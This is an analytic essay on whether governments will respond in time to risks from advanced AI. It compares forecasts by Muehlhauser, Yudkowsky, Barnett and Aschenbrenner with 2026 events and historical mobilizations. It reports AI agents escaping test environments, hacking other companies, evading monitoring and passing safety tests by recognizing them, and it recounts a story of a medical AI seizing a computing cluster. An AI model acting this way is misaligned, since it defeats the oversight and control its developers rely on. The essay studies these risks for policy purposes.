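In 2013, Muehlhauser wrote up an argument that the world's leaders would handle human-level AI well without special efforts by the people who worried about it. The argument's structure came from the researcher Carl Shulman, though Muehlhauser noted that Shulman might not accept the details. Muehlhauser did not endorse the argument.

The argument's first claim is that visible signals will precede powerful AI. New ideas usually need years of tweaking, performance in fields such as speech and vision improved fairly smoothly, and researchers could chart any growth in AI's ability to improve itself. The second is that leaders who see such signals will take safety measures. They dealt effectively with the risk of asteroid strikes, and an AI disaster would hit them and their own people, so they have a stronger selfish reason for caution than they do on climate change. The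 third is that these measures will be enough. Leaders can use simple rules, such as asking Nobel laureates, to find out what the best experts think. Early AI can help make later AI safe, and countries may be able to overcome an arms race.

Muehlhauser put the chance that powerful AI would arrive without visible signals above 10%. He thought leaders often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, and gave the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War as examples of issues they had handled badly. He also thought any measures they took would probably be insufficient.

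Each step depends on the one before, so the probabilities multiply. If there is a 90% chance that signals come first, the other two steps need about 75% each for the argument to make a good outcome more likely than not. If leaders have an 80% chance of acting and their measures have a 40% chance of being enough, the chance that all three steps hold is 29%.

### Why Yudkowsky expected no fire alarm

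People may see signs of danger and still not act. Yudkowsky argued in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that this would happen with AGI. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. When three real students sat together, five out of eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If each of the three had reacted independently at the solitary rate, at least one would have done so 98% of the time.

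Yudkowsky attributes this to people's fear of looking foolish in a group. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected no equivalent for AGI, because people could dispute every sign of it. Whenever a machine does something impressive, a sceptic can reply that the task was easier than it looked, as many did after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

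His prediction that experts would keep disagreeing has held up well. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, but forecasts of powerful AI still differ by decades. Anthropic polled its staff and the American public in August 2026 and found that 91% of the staff who replied, but only 39% of the public, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Their forecasts differed even though the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

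Yudkowsky was less right about what people would be willing to say. He wrote that there would never be a time when people could act on the danger without fear of looking stupid, but in 2026 AI companies' own employees and chief executives publicly called for ways to slow development. They had not agreed on a date for AGI, but people can agree that a danger deserves action without agreeing on when it will arrive. Yudkowsky did allow that short forecasts might become respectable very near the end, so a defender can say that 2026 is that moment, though nobody can check this until it is too late to matter.

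The AI researcher Oren Etzioni was more hopeful and proposed watching for "canaries", achievements such as fully self-driving cars that would show human-level AI approaching. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* objects that the time between these achievements and AGI may be too short to be useful. This is the problem of the window W again, since a sign that comes one year before the danger is of little use to a legislature that needs three years to act.

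### Barnett and the inattentive humanity

A warning shot is a limited harm or near miss that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act, even if it doesn't settle when AGI will arrive. Barnett's optimism rests on governments reacting to such evidence. In his 2023 essay on the social response to AI risk, he criticized the "assumption of an inattentive humanity", the idea that society will ignore the risk and regulate AI only if a small group of worried researchers makes it do so.

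One of his examples was a 2022 story by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, in which a medical AI hacks a large computing cluster and contacts ordinary people over the internet, and the public forgets the news as quickly as it would forget an oil spill. Schubert objected at the time that people understand oil spills, whereas an accident with a new technology that grows more powerful every year would make them fear the next one.

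Barnett thought events had strengthened Schubert's point. In 2023 leading scientists signed a statement that AI might cause extinction, Britain held a summit on AI safety, Congress held hearings, and President Biden issued an executive order on AI. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless, and the timing suggested to Barnett that impressive language models had prompted it more than activists had. He expected the rules to grow stricter as the systems grew more capable, because people often think ahead and listen to informed experts, capabilities would rise noticeably over years, and people naturally care about not being killed by AI.

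Barnett did not expect the rules to be wise, and he worried more about hasty and badly designed ones than about a lack of rules. For example, Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998 to stop piracy, and some critics think its ban on breaking digital locks discouraged research on encryption.

Barnett's most specific forecast concerned deception, where a model behaves well in tests to hide what it would do elsewhere. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had doubted that governments would ever adopt tests that could cope with this. Barnett estimated a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. A sensible rule might require developers to test a model in a simulation, question it after altering its internal settings, or check its answers with a separate lie detector.

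### The escapes of summer 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 came close to Hobbhahn's story. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked other companies, and more cases then emerged. Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had slipped past guardrails, escaped testing environments or tried to avoid monitoring. Most incidents had caused no known harm outside the companies, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

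The news did not fade within days. On September 29, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI). Schubert and Barnett were right, and Hobbhahn wrong, about whether people would respond.

President Trump called the accord the companies signed "morally binding". Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) describes it as a one-page pact that asks for "four layers of controls and auditing" and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei signed it and called it only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies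 instead of regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

In December the signatories (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) added deadlines. They agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They also promised minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have independent board committees review compliance by the same day. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, the controls are meant to ensure that models do not access other systems "in unexpected ways". This commitment addresses the risk of losing control of AI, and officials would hardly have asked for it without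 the summer's incidents.

The pledges are voluntary, and they set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor that a company picks and can replace has the same reason to be tactful that METR acknowledged when it assessed four developers. In Tan's model of a race, limited disasters deter no one unless they lead governments to change the payoffs. So far the accord has changed them little beyond making it embarrassing to break a public promise.

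Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to follow the matter in early October, the week after the accord (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). At its first official meeting, on October 15, its members began a 120-day period that ends in mid-February and agreed to commission a report that will cover "model control and accountability", among other risks. One of its vice chairs is to build a system for companies to report incidents. The meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the government's main civilian body for defending computer networks, was absent.

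A day after that meeting, CISA and two other federal bodies published advice for AI developers. They recommended stronger barriers around test environments, outside auditors, and policies for when to shut a test down, and warned companies not to rely on AI alone to monitor other AI. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) describes the guidance as voluntary and as the government's most detailed on the subject.

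### What became of Barnett's evidence

Barnett's main evidence in 2023, Biden's executive order, lasted less than fifteen months. Voluntary promises had also preceded that order. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described them as "an important bridge to government action". Fifteen companies had signed by September 2023, including Microsoft and Amazon, which are not among the six signatories of 2026.

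Federal agencies then completed on time every task that the order had set for its first 270 days, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). This is evidence that government can carry out a decision about AI. But the order mostly directed the government itself, according to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required developers of the largest models to report regularly on their safety tests, but never finalized it. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

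The new president cancelled the order because he disagreed with it, not because AI had become less salient, and he could do so without asking Congress. The EU's law has lasted better. Its high-risk rules are now due to take effect 12 to 16 months late, but lawmakers had to pass an amendment to postpone them, and the other parts of the law still bind companies.

Barnett's forecast has not yet been fulfilled, with eight of its eleven years left. No federal law requires developers to check their models for deception. California's SB 53 comes closest. It requires large developers to tell the state if a model deceives them to get around their controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, but it does not prescribe tests to uncover such deception.

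Three years have passed without such a rule, which should lower the forecast. If the chance of a rule were the same every year, a 60% chance over eleven years would leave 1 − 0.4^(8/11), or 49%, for the remaining eight, and a 90% chance would leave 81%. The assumption of a constant chance is crude, and the two obvious corrections would move the estimate in opposite directions. The summer's incidents and the promised controls make a rule likelier than it was in 2024, but the current president, who can veto bills until January 2029, makes one less likely for the next two years. Habryka's doubt about quality has also grown stronger as models have become better at recognizing tests. A law that required only a simulated test might satisfy the wording of Barnett's forecast but catch little.

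### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

The escapes mostly alarmed specialists and officials, but the cyberattacks that followed in autumn reached banks, courts and ministries. Attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs in which AI agents carry out the stages of a break-in. Security testers had built such tools to probe their clients' defences. The FBI says the best known, Artex, lets people with little technical skill attack many targets at once (Greig 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Canadian officials handled cases in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's systems less than three hours after choosing it.

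The totals are uncertain. Security firms told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. Nippon.com reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring. CISA confirmed many incidents involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, but would not tell Greig how many agencies attackers had hit. Several US departments, the CIA and the FBI disclosed breaches in the same weeks, though some may not have involved AI.

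Warnings had come first, as the argument for hope predicts. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said that AI would transform hacking and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". On November 3 Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the country faced an unprecedented rise in incidents because attackers could now exploit "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long" (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The organizations that tolerated these vulnerabilities were in much the same position as the hospitals that knew the five-item checklist and did not use it.

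Governments then reacted within weeks, almost entirely with advice. On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and stressed that attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). CISA issued an alert dated November 30, and the FBI director promoted a six-step programme for organisations a day later (Zurier 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). Switzerland, Italy and Germany published similar alerts (Otto 2026, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*). In December the NCSC told organisations that progress in the leading models had changed the risks for every organisation (NCSC 2026, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*). Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit,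 asked two House subcommittees for "Congressional leadership to shore up our institutions" (Leiserson 2026, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*).

In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), CISA recommended that organisations take unneeded systems off the internet, install security updates promptly, use stronger logins and rehearse their response to a break-in. The only compulsory rule it pointed to was an existing directive on security updates, which binds only federal agencies.

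This is sensible and may be the fastest help available. But a warning shot is useful only if people learn about the larger danger, and here they mostly learned to update their software. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks partly to cheap, capable open models and to illegal resellers of access to other models. A government that saw the attacks as a preview of what stronger models will do might try to limit who can get such models, or require developers to test how much they help attackers. CISA's alert was about defenders and did not address the supply of models. Because people chose the targets, the attacks also provide good evidence about misuse but little about whether anyone can control an AI that pursues its own goals.

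### Which dangers voters notice

Polls suggest that the public worries more about the everyday effects of AI than about losing control of it. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults, 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, about two-thirds were concerned that people would give up human relationships for AI companions, and 61% were concerned about the electricity AI uses. In a YouGov poll that summer, 43% were concerned about AI ending the human race.

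The polls used different samples and questions, so the gap between them is only approximate. Forty-three per cent is also a large share for an idea that few people took seriously ten years earlier. Some of the support for rules is general. In 2025, Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. But it is easy to agree with a pollster, and the answers don't show whether people would change their vote over the issue.

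Votes are a better measure of that. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in ten states in November 2026, and voters sided against the data centers in nearly all of them. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. In the congressional elections on the same day, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale. The Democrats won both houses. The publication Transformer judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although campaign groups that favour AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly.

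| Event | What it binds anyone to do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Federal agencies had to complete a list of tasks | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Companies must comply or risk fines | In force, with the high-risk rules postponed |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nothing by law | Six companies have promised to hire auditors by December 31 |
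| Local votes on data centers, November 2026 | Restrictions on building that vary from place to place | Voters took the restrictive side in nearly every case |
| Midterm elections, November 2026 | Nothing yet | The new Congress sits in January |
| Alerts on AI-assisted attacks, November 2026 | Nothing new | Governments are urging organisations to follow them |

The dangers with the clearest local victims have produced the most binding action in the United States. This is unsurprising, because a household can read its electricity bill, while the evidence about a model that evades its monitors is inside a company, and only a few people can interpret it. Expecting powerful AI is a good reason to expect more public attention to AI, since more people will lose work to it or live near its data centers. It is a weaker reason to expect attention to loss of control, unless failures like those of the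 summer keep becoming public.

### Whether attention to one danger brings action on another

Attention to jobs and power bills could still help reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because restrictions on data centers limit the supply of computing power whatever the voters' motives. Forty-one local measures will probably not slow the leading developers much, because they can build elsewhere, but a national limit would be a crude way to slow development.

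A law passed to address one harm can also create an agency whose staff and legal powers officials later use against another. The EU, for example, could build on the AI Act when it banned sexualized deepfake systems.

The same ban is also the best evidence that attention to one AI harm does not automatically spread to others. European lawmakers passed it in the same law that postponed the high-risk rules, which address less visible harms. Legislators have limited time, and those who have voted for a law to protect children from chatbots can tell voters they have dealt with AI.

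Suppose, to take an invented example, that concern about jobs, bills and chatbots doubles the chance of a federal AI law in the next two years from 30% to 60%. If only one such law in four would contain a serious requirement on loss of control, the chance of getting that requirement rises from 7.5% to 15%. Most of the added chance is of a law without it. If the campaign groups that did well in November could raise the share from one in four to one in two, the chance of getting the requirement would reach 30%, so persuading the sponsors of a popular bill to add a clause may achieve as much as the rise in public concern.

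WilmerHale expects AI to top Congress's agenda in January, with hearings and subpoenas. If the hearings cover only electricity prices and children's chatbots, that would support Muehlhauser's doubts. A bill on either subject that also made the accord's audits mandatory would support Barnett's view, even if the president vetoed it.

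## Wartime and emergency mobilizations as precedents

Governments responded to the cyberattacks of autumn 2026 mostly with advice. In a few earlier emergencies, they directed money, people and legal powers to one urgent goal much faster than usual. Optimists about AI point to how fast these mobilizations went once they began, while pessimists point to how long governments had ignored the warnings.

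### American war production

In 1939 the US Army had fewer than 200,000 men, and soldiers on manoeuvres carried broomsticks instead of rifles. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996) reports that American factories made 309 tanks in 1940 and 29,500 in 1943. Annual aircraft production rose from 5,865 in 1939 to 96,379 in 1944, and war spending rose from under 2% of national output to 40%.

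The American mobilization began slowly. Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, but Americans disagreed about how great the danger was and what to do about it. President Franklin Roosevelt tried one agency after another, and did not create one with authority over all the others until May 1943. In *The Paradox of Planning*, Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) searched the monthly figures to find when munitions output began to climb steeply. For the total and for most kinds of weapon, it was January 1942, the month after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor and 28 months after the invasion of Poland.

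Some of that lag may have been unavoidable, because new factories had to be built before they could produce anything. Spending on them came to about $2 billion in 1940, over $4 billion in 1941 and almost $8.5 billion in 1942.

Historians have usually credited the mobilization's later success to central planning. Officials at first gave so many contracts the top priority rating that it became meaningless, and they had to create higher ones. In 1943 they turned to rationing steel, copper and aluminium. But munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the rationing plan became compulsory that July, so Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the plan came too late to explain the success. They compare the mobilization to the gold rush of 1849. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2024) found that aircraft plants met surging orders by improving their production methods, especially where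 they were already short of capacity.

This should encourage optimists, because it suggests that a government can mobilize quickly without being well organized if it places enormous orders for things that firms can learn to make. Gropman adds that this was no miracle, since the country had abundant raw materials, a skilled workforce and two oceans to keep bombers away, and it mostly converted industries it already had. Chrysler, for example, went from making cars to making tanks. No existing industry could similarly switch to keeping control of AI more capable than people.

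### The atomic bomb and the space race

In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with help from the physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to Roosevelt that a uranium bomb was conceivable and that Germany seemed to be supporting the research. Roosevelt set up a committee in October. The government spent its first $6,000 on the work in February 1940, according to Gosling's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (2010). Two American scientific reviews in 1941 gave no assurance that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war. In July a British committee reported that one could be ready in about two years. Roosevelt approved faster research that October and the bomb programme in January 1942, 29 months after Einstein's letter.

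Scientists and engineers tested a bomb 42 months later, in July 1945. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times the first estimate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Its spending peaked at 0.4% of national output. In February 1944, congressional leaders promised the War Department whatever money it needed, although they knew almost nothing about the project.

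The space race also followed a warning. The Soviet Union had said in August 1955 that it planned to launch a satellite, but Sputnik's launch on October 4, 1957 still shocked Americans. Congress began hearings in November. By NASA's account, President Dwight Eisenhower asked Congress for a civilian space agency in April 1958 and signed the law creating it on July 29, and the agency opened on October 1. Congress funded the Apollo programme in 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first person into space, and astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969. Apollo's spending also peaked at 0.4% of national output.

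The Congressional Research Service compares these two successes with the American response to the oil crises of the 1970s. President Jimmy Carter called that effort the "moral equivalent of war", but federal spending on energy research peaked at 0.1% of national output. The bomb and Moon projects each had a single goal, and the government was the customer. Energy research had to provide a variety of fuels, satisfy private buyers and protect the environment, and these goals sometimes conflicted. A federal corporation for synthetic fuels closed in 1986, after oil prices had fallen.

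### The laws of 2001 and 2008

In September 1999 a commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned that Americans would probably die on American soil, possibly in large numbers. On September 11, 2001, terrorists killed almost 3,000 people. Within three days Congress voted for military force and $40 billion in emergency money. The Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, became law after 45 days, and a law creating a federal agency to screen air passengers followed in November.

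The House voted on the Patriot Act the day after its sponsors introduced the final text. The government used a section of the act to justify the mass collection of telephone records, which Congress ended in 2015. Barnett worried that frightened legislators would pass hasty, badly designed rules on AI, and the Patriot Act is one of the better examples of how that happens.

The bank rescue of 2008 went less smoothly. The economist Raghuram Rajan had warned central bankers in August 2005 that new financial products were making a severe crisis more likely. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, 2008, and five days later the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets. The House rejected the plan on September 29. Share prices plunged, and Congress passed a revised version on October 3. The Treasury then decided to put much of the money directly into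 banks instead.

Treasury officials had drafted an outline of such a rescue in April, and a head start like that can save months in an emergency. The equivalent for AI would be draft legislation that Congress could take up the week after a disaster.

### Covid-19 from January to March 2020

Both sides cite Covid-19 more than any other case because the United States did very badly at some tasks and very well at others in the same year.

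Chinese officials reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on December 31, 2019, and scientists published the genome of the virus on January 11. German researchers designed a working test within days. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, designed its own and sent it to state laboratories in early February, but a faulty component made it useless to most of them. Hospital laboratories needed the drug regulator's permission to use their own tests, a rule the regulator did not relax until February 29. By then South Korea was testing about 10,000 people a day, while the United States had tested a few thousand in all.

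The main failure was that officials could not see where the virus was spreading. It happened at an agency with great expertise and a worldwide reputation, so expertise does not guarantee competence under pressure. The delay was also harmful. If infections double every three days, a two-week delay multiplies them by about 25.

Aschenbrenner recalls this period in "The Project", part IV of his 2024 AI forecast *Situational Awareness*. In late February he was in "utter despair", convinced that a plague was coming and that almost nobody took it seriously. All he could do was buy masks and bet against the stock market. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had voted to spend more than 10% of national output. He concluded that people find it too hard to see where an exponential trend is going, but that a threat sets off an extraordinary response once it is close enough.

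Trump declared a national emergency on March 13, 2020, and the main relief law, worth about $2.2 trillion, followed on March 27 after passing the Senate 96 to 0. Millions of households had received payments by mid-April. The law also added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, but states had to pay this through old computer systems, and many people waited weeks or months. Fraud took perhaps $100 billion of the unemployment money during the pandemic. Congress acted in two weeks, but the offices carrying out its decision were no more capable than before.

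### Operation Warp Speed

On May 15, 2020, the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, treatments and tests. D'Souza and Snyder, in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, put its budget at about $18 billion. Some of that came from other health programmes, including $6 billion meant for the national stockpile of medical supplies. By their figures, the programme cost less than the losses from one day of the pandemic.

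The programme backed six vaccines at once, using three kinds of technology. D’Souza and Snyder explain why variety mattered with estimates for some of the candidates available at the time. Four of the most promising vaccines each had a 29% chance of success. If their chances had been independent, at least one would have succeeded with probability

1 − (1 − 0.29)⁴ = 75%.

But three of the four used the same method, so one flaw could have made all three fail, and the true figure was 63%. Replacing one of the three with a vaccine based on messenger RNA (mRNA), a method never before used in an approved vaccine, raised the figure to 66%, even though the mRNA vaccine had only a 22% chance of success. A gain of three percentage points is worth billions of dollars when a vaccine would prevent trillions of dollars in losses.

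The government also paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. By the end of 2020, it had used the Defense Production Act 18 times for the programme. That law lets the president put government orders first. The regulator authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 11, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and authorized Moderna's a week later. A study that D'Souza and Snyder cite estimated that the vaccines saved 140,000 American lives within six months.

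Operation Warp Speed was not solely responsible for the Covid-19 vaccines. Pfizer paid for its own research and signed a contract only to sell doses, and Moderna had given a volunteer its first dose in March 2020, two months before the programme existed. Scientists had worked on mRNA for decades and had studied a related virus, SARS, after an outbreak in 2003. Distribution was also slower than planned. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December but reached about 3 million.

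An AI programme could copy the vaccine programme's portfolio approach and fund several different methods of controlling advanced AI, including a few long shots. The trials would be hard to copy, because testing a vaccine on tens of thousands of volunteers could show within months whether it worked, but an AI system that passes every safety test may have done so because it recognized that it was being tested.

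### What Congress paid for afterwards

In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic. That was roughly 3% of the relief law of March 2020, and Congress never funded the whole plan. A fund for poorer countries that opened at the World Bank in 2022 raised around $2 billion in its first years, while experts at the bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) had estimated the funding gap at about $10 billion a year. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but left the disputed rules on sharing samples of dangerous viruses for later talks. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled almost $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, the most successful vaccine technology of 2020.

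D’Souza and Snyder call this pattern "panic and neglect", and propose a standing task force that would rehearse for the next emergency.

The pattern matters for AI because it means governments respond much better to harm than to risk, even right after a pandemic that killed more than a million Americans. A country can recover from a pandemic and do better next time, but if a first loss of control over AI were irreversible, the government's ability to react would be of no use.

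### How long the delays lasted

The table measures each delay from an early credible warning to the point at which the government began to act at full scale.

| Case | Warning | Full-scale action | Delay | Result once action began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War production | Invasion of Poland, September 1939 | Munitions output takes off, January 1942 | 28 months | 86% of peak output in 18 months |
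| Atomic bomb | Einstein's letter, August 1939 | Roosevelt's approval, January 1942 | 29 months | Successful test in 42 months |
| Space agency | Soviet satellite plan, August 1955 | Hearings in Congress, November 1957 | 27 months | NASA opens in 11 months |
| Anti-terrorism laws | Hart and Rudman's report, September 1999 | Emergency votes, September 2001 | 24 months | Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks |
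| Bank rescue | Rajan's speech, August 2005 | Treasury's request, September 2008 | 37 months | Law in 13 days |
| Pandemic relief | Wuhan report, December 2019 | National emergency, March 2020 | 2½ months | Law in 14 days |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Wuhan report, December 2019 | Warp Speed, May 2020 | 4½ months | First authorization in 7 months |

Which event counts as the warning is a matter of judgement. If the delay before the bank rescue is counted from August 2007, when credit markets first froze, it is 13 months instead of 37. The pandemic response looks fast only because its delay is counted from the outbreak. Experts had warned of a pandemic for decades, and in 2019 the US health department rehearsed a response to an imaginary flu from China.

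Most of the delays ended with a shock, such as Pearl Harbor or the fall of Lehman Brothers. The atomic bomb is the partial exception. Roosevelt agreed to speed up the research two months before Pearl Harbor, based on a scientific report about a weapon that did not yet exist. It helped that Europe was already at war and that the report came from scientists his advisers trusted.

Suppose people had only twelve months between the first clear sign of danger from AI and irreversible harm. A response that began as late as any of the first five did would not have started in time. The two pandemic responses would have finished within the year, the vaccines with less than a month to spare. With four years, the space agency and the two sets of laws would also have come in time, and war production would have come close to its peak two months before the deadline, but the bomb would have come almost two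 years late.

In past emergencies, governments passed laws within days or weeks, but results took much longer when people had to build or discover something. An emergency mobilization could in principle restrain AI quickly, since ordering a halt to a training run requires building very little. Making powerful AI safe would depend on research, and might take as long as developing the atomic bomb did.

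### What the successful cases had in common

Five conditions seem to explain why some mobilizations went well. Some resemble Schubert's conditions for sleepwalking, but his are about whether people act at all, while these are about whether money and legal powers work once people act. The ratings in the table are rough.

| Case | Visible enemy or harm | Agreed remedy | Money the main limit | Expertise to hand | Remedy gives no rival an advantage |
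|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War production | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Atomic bomb | Partly | Yes | At first | Yes | Yes |
| Moon landing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Anti-terrorism laws | Yes | Mostly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Bank rescue | Yes | Not at first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic relief | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
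| Energy research, 1970s | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Making powerful AI safe | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Building powerful AI faster | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Yes |

Making AI safe does not fully meet any of the conditions. Cyberattacks and escaped agents are visible, but an irreversible loss of control has not happened. Some experts want a ban, others a licence to train or a 60-day wait, and others no new rules at all. More money would pay for safety research and inspectors, but pacing mainly requires developers to forgo progress, and a bigger budget does not change that. A country that slows down also loses ground to its rivals.

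In every past case in the table, the remedy gave no rival an advantage. These mobilizations therefore don't show how governments behave when caution helps a competitor. Arms control is better evidence on that point, and it was slower than mobilization.

### Mobilizing to build AI faster

The main objection to taking hope from these cases is that the conditions that make mobilization easy apply much better to a race to build AI than to an effort to restrain it, as the last two rows of the table show. A government that feared China could order more chips and power stations from firms that already know how to supply them, and no rival would benefit.

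A US executive order of November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) launched the Genesis Mission, which uses AI and the national laboratories to speed up science, and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, a student essay in the Hamiltonian Journal, argues that this is too small. It proposes a national consortium modelled partly on the wartime production board, whose first task would be to speed up power supply and shared computing for artificial general intelligence. The plan includes safety research among several kinds of research that no company would fund alone.

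Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, argues that in two of the most admired American efforts, the United States was racing rivals who were not competing. The scientists who urged Roosevelt to build a bomb feared that Hitler would get one first. But Germany decided against a full-scale programme in June 1942, because its officials thought a bomb would take three or four years and they needed the workers and materials elsewhere. American officials had little reliable intelligence about this until late in the war, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

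The second case is the "missile gap". After Sputnik, the US Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles by 1960 or 1961. A secret 1961 estimate put the number at four, while the United States had about forty. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the problem at RAND, later wrote that his fear of a Soviet lead had been based on an illusion. Belfield thinks the two efforts may have brought the bomb forward by a decade and the missiles by about five years.

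Those figures are guesses about a history that did not happen. American intelligence also underestimated a rival, since some officials expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to copy the bomb and it took four years. Belfield says the scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew in 1939, but he objects that nobody checked carefully enough whether the race was real, and that secrecy made checking harder. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany no longer had a bomb programme to deter, he resigned, the only scientist to do so.

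The position is less clear for AI than in either case. Chinese companies are certainly building advanced models, so there is some race. But an American sprint would depend on whether the Chinese government is sprinting towards AI far more capable than people. In RAND's exercise, the players learned from intelligence reports that China had committed $200 billion to such a sprint. Real intelligence reports can be wrong, as US estimates of Soviet missiles were in 1957.

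Good intelligence about a rival could lower the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that sprinting adds 10 percentage points to that risk, and that holding back adds 30 if the rival sprints and none if it doesn't. A government that thinks its rival is 40% likely to be sprinting would sprint, because holding back would add 12 points on average. If it knew for certain what the rival was doing, it would sprint only when the rival did, and the average added risk would fall from 10 points to 4.

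### Using the same powers to restrain

Aschenbrenner thinks a government AGI project could make AI safer. In Situational Awareness he forecast that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and that some form of government project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expected alarming demonstrations of AI, perhaps of systems hacking critical infrastructure, to help bring this about. He also expected the leading companies to "voluntarily" merge into a national effort and Congress to spend trillions on chips and power.

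The forecast has about a year left. The summer's escapes and the autumn's attacks roughly fit the alarming demonstrations he described. But so far the companies have signed a voluntary accord on safety controls and remain competitors.

He argues for the project mostly on grounds of security and command. He thinks no private company can protect its models from Chinese spies, and that a chief executive should not control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. If its models were secure, the country could "spend some of our lead" on safety, delaying a training run when the warning signs looked bad. The government could also enforce rules against the spread of dangerous AI to other states. He thinks regulation would be too slow during months when the situation changed every week.

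Merging American AI developers could ease race pressure among them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, when rivalry is strongest and each team's capability is public, the risk of disaster is 86% with six teams and 67% with two. If five American developers were racing one Chinese rival, merging the five into one would therefore cut the risk by 19 points. The remaining risk would still be very high, though, and a government project might alarm China into racing harder.

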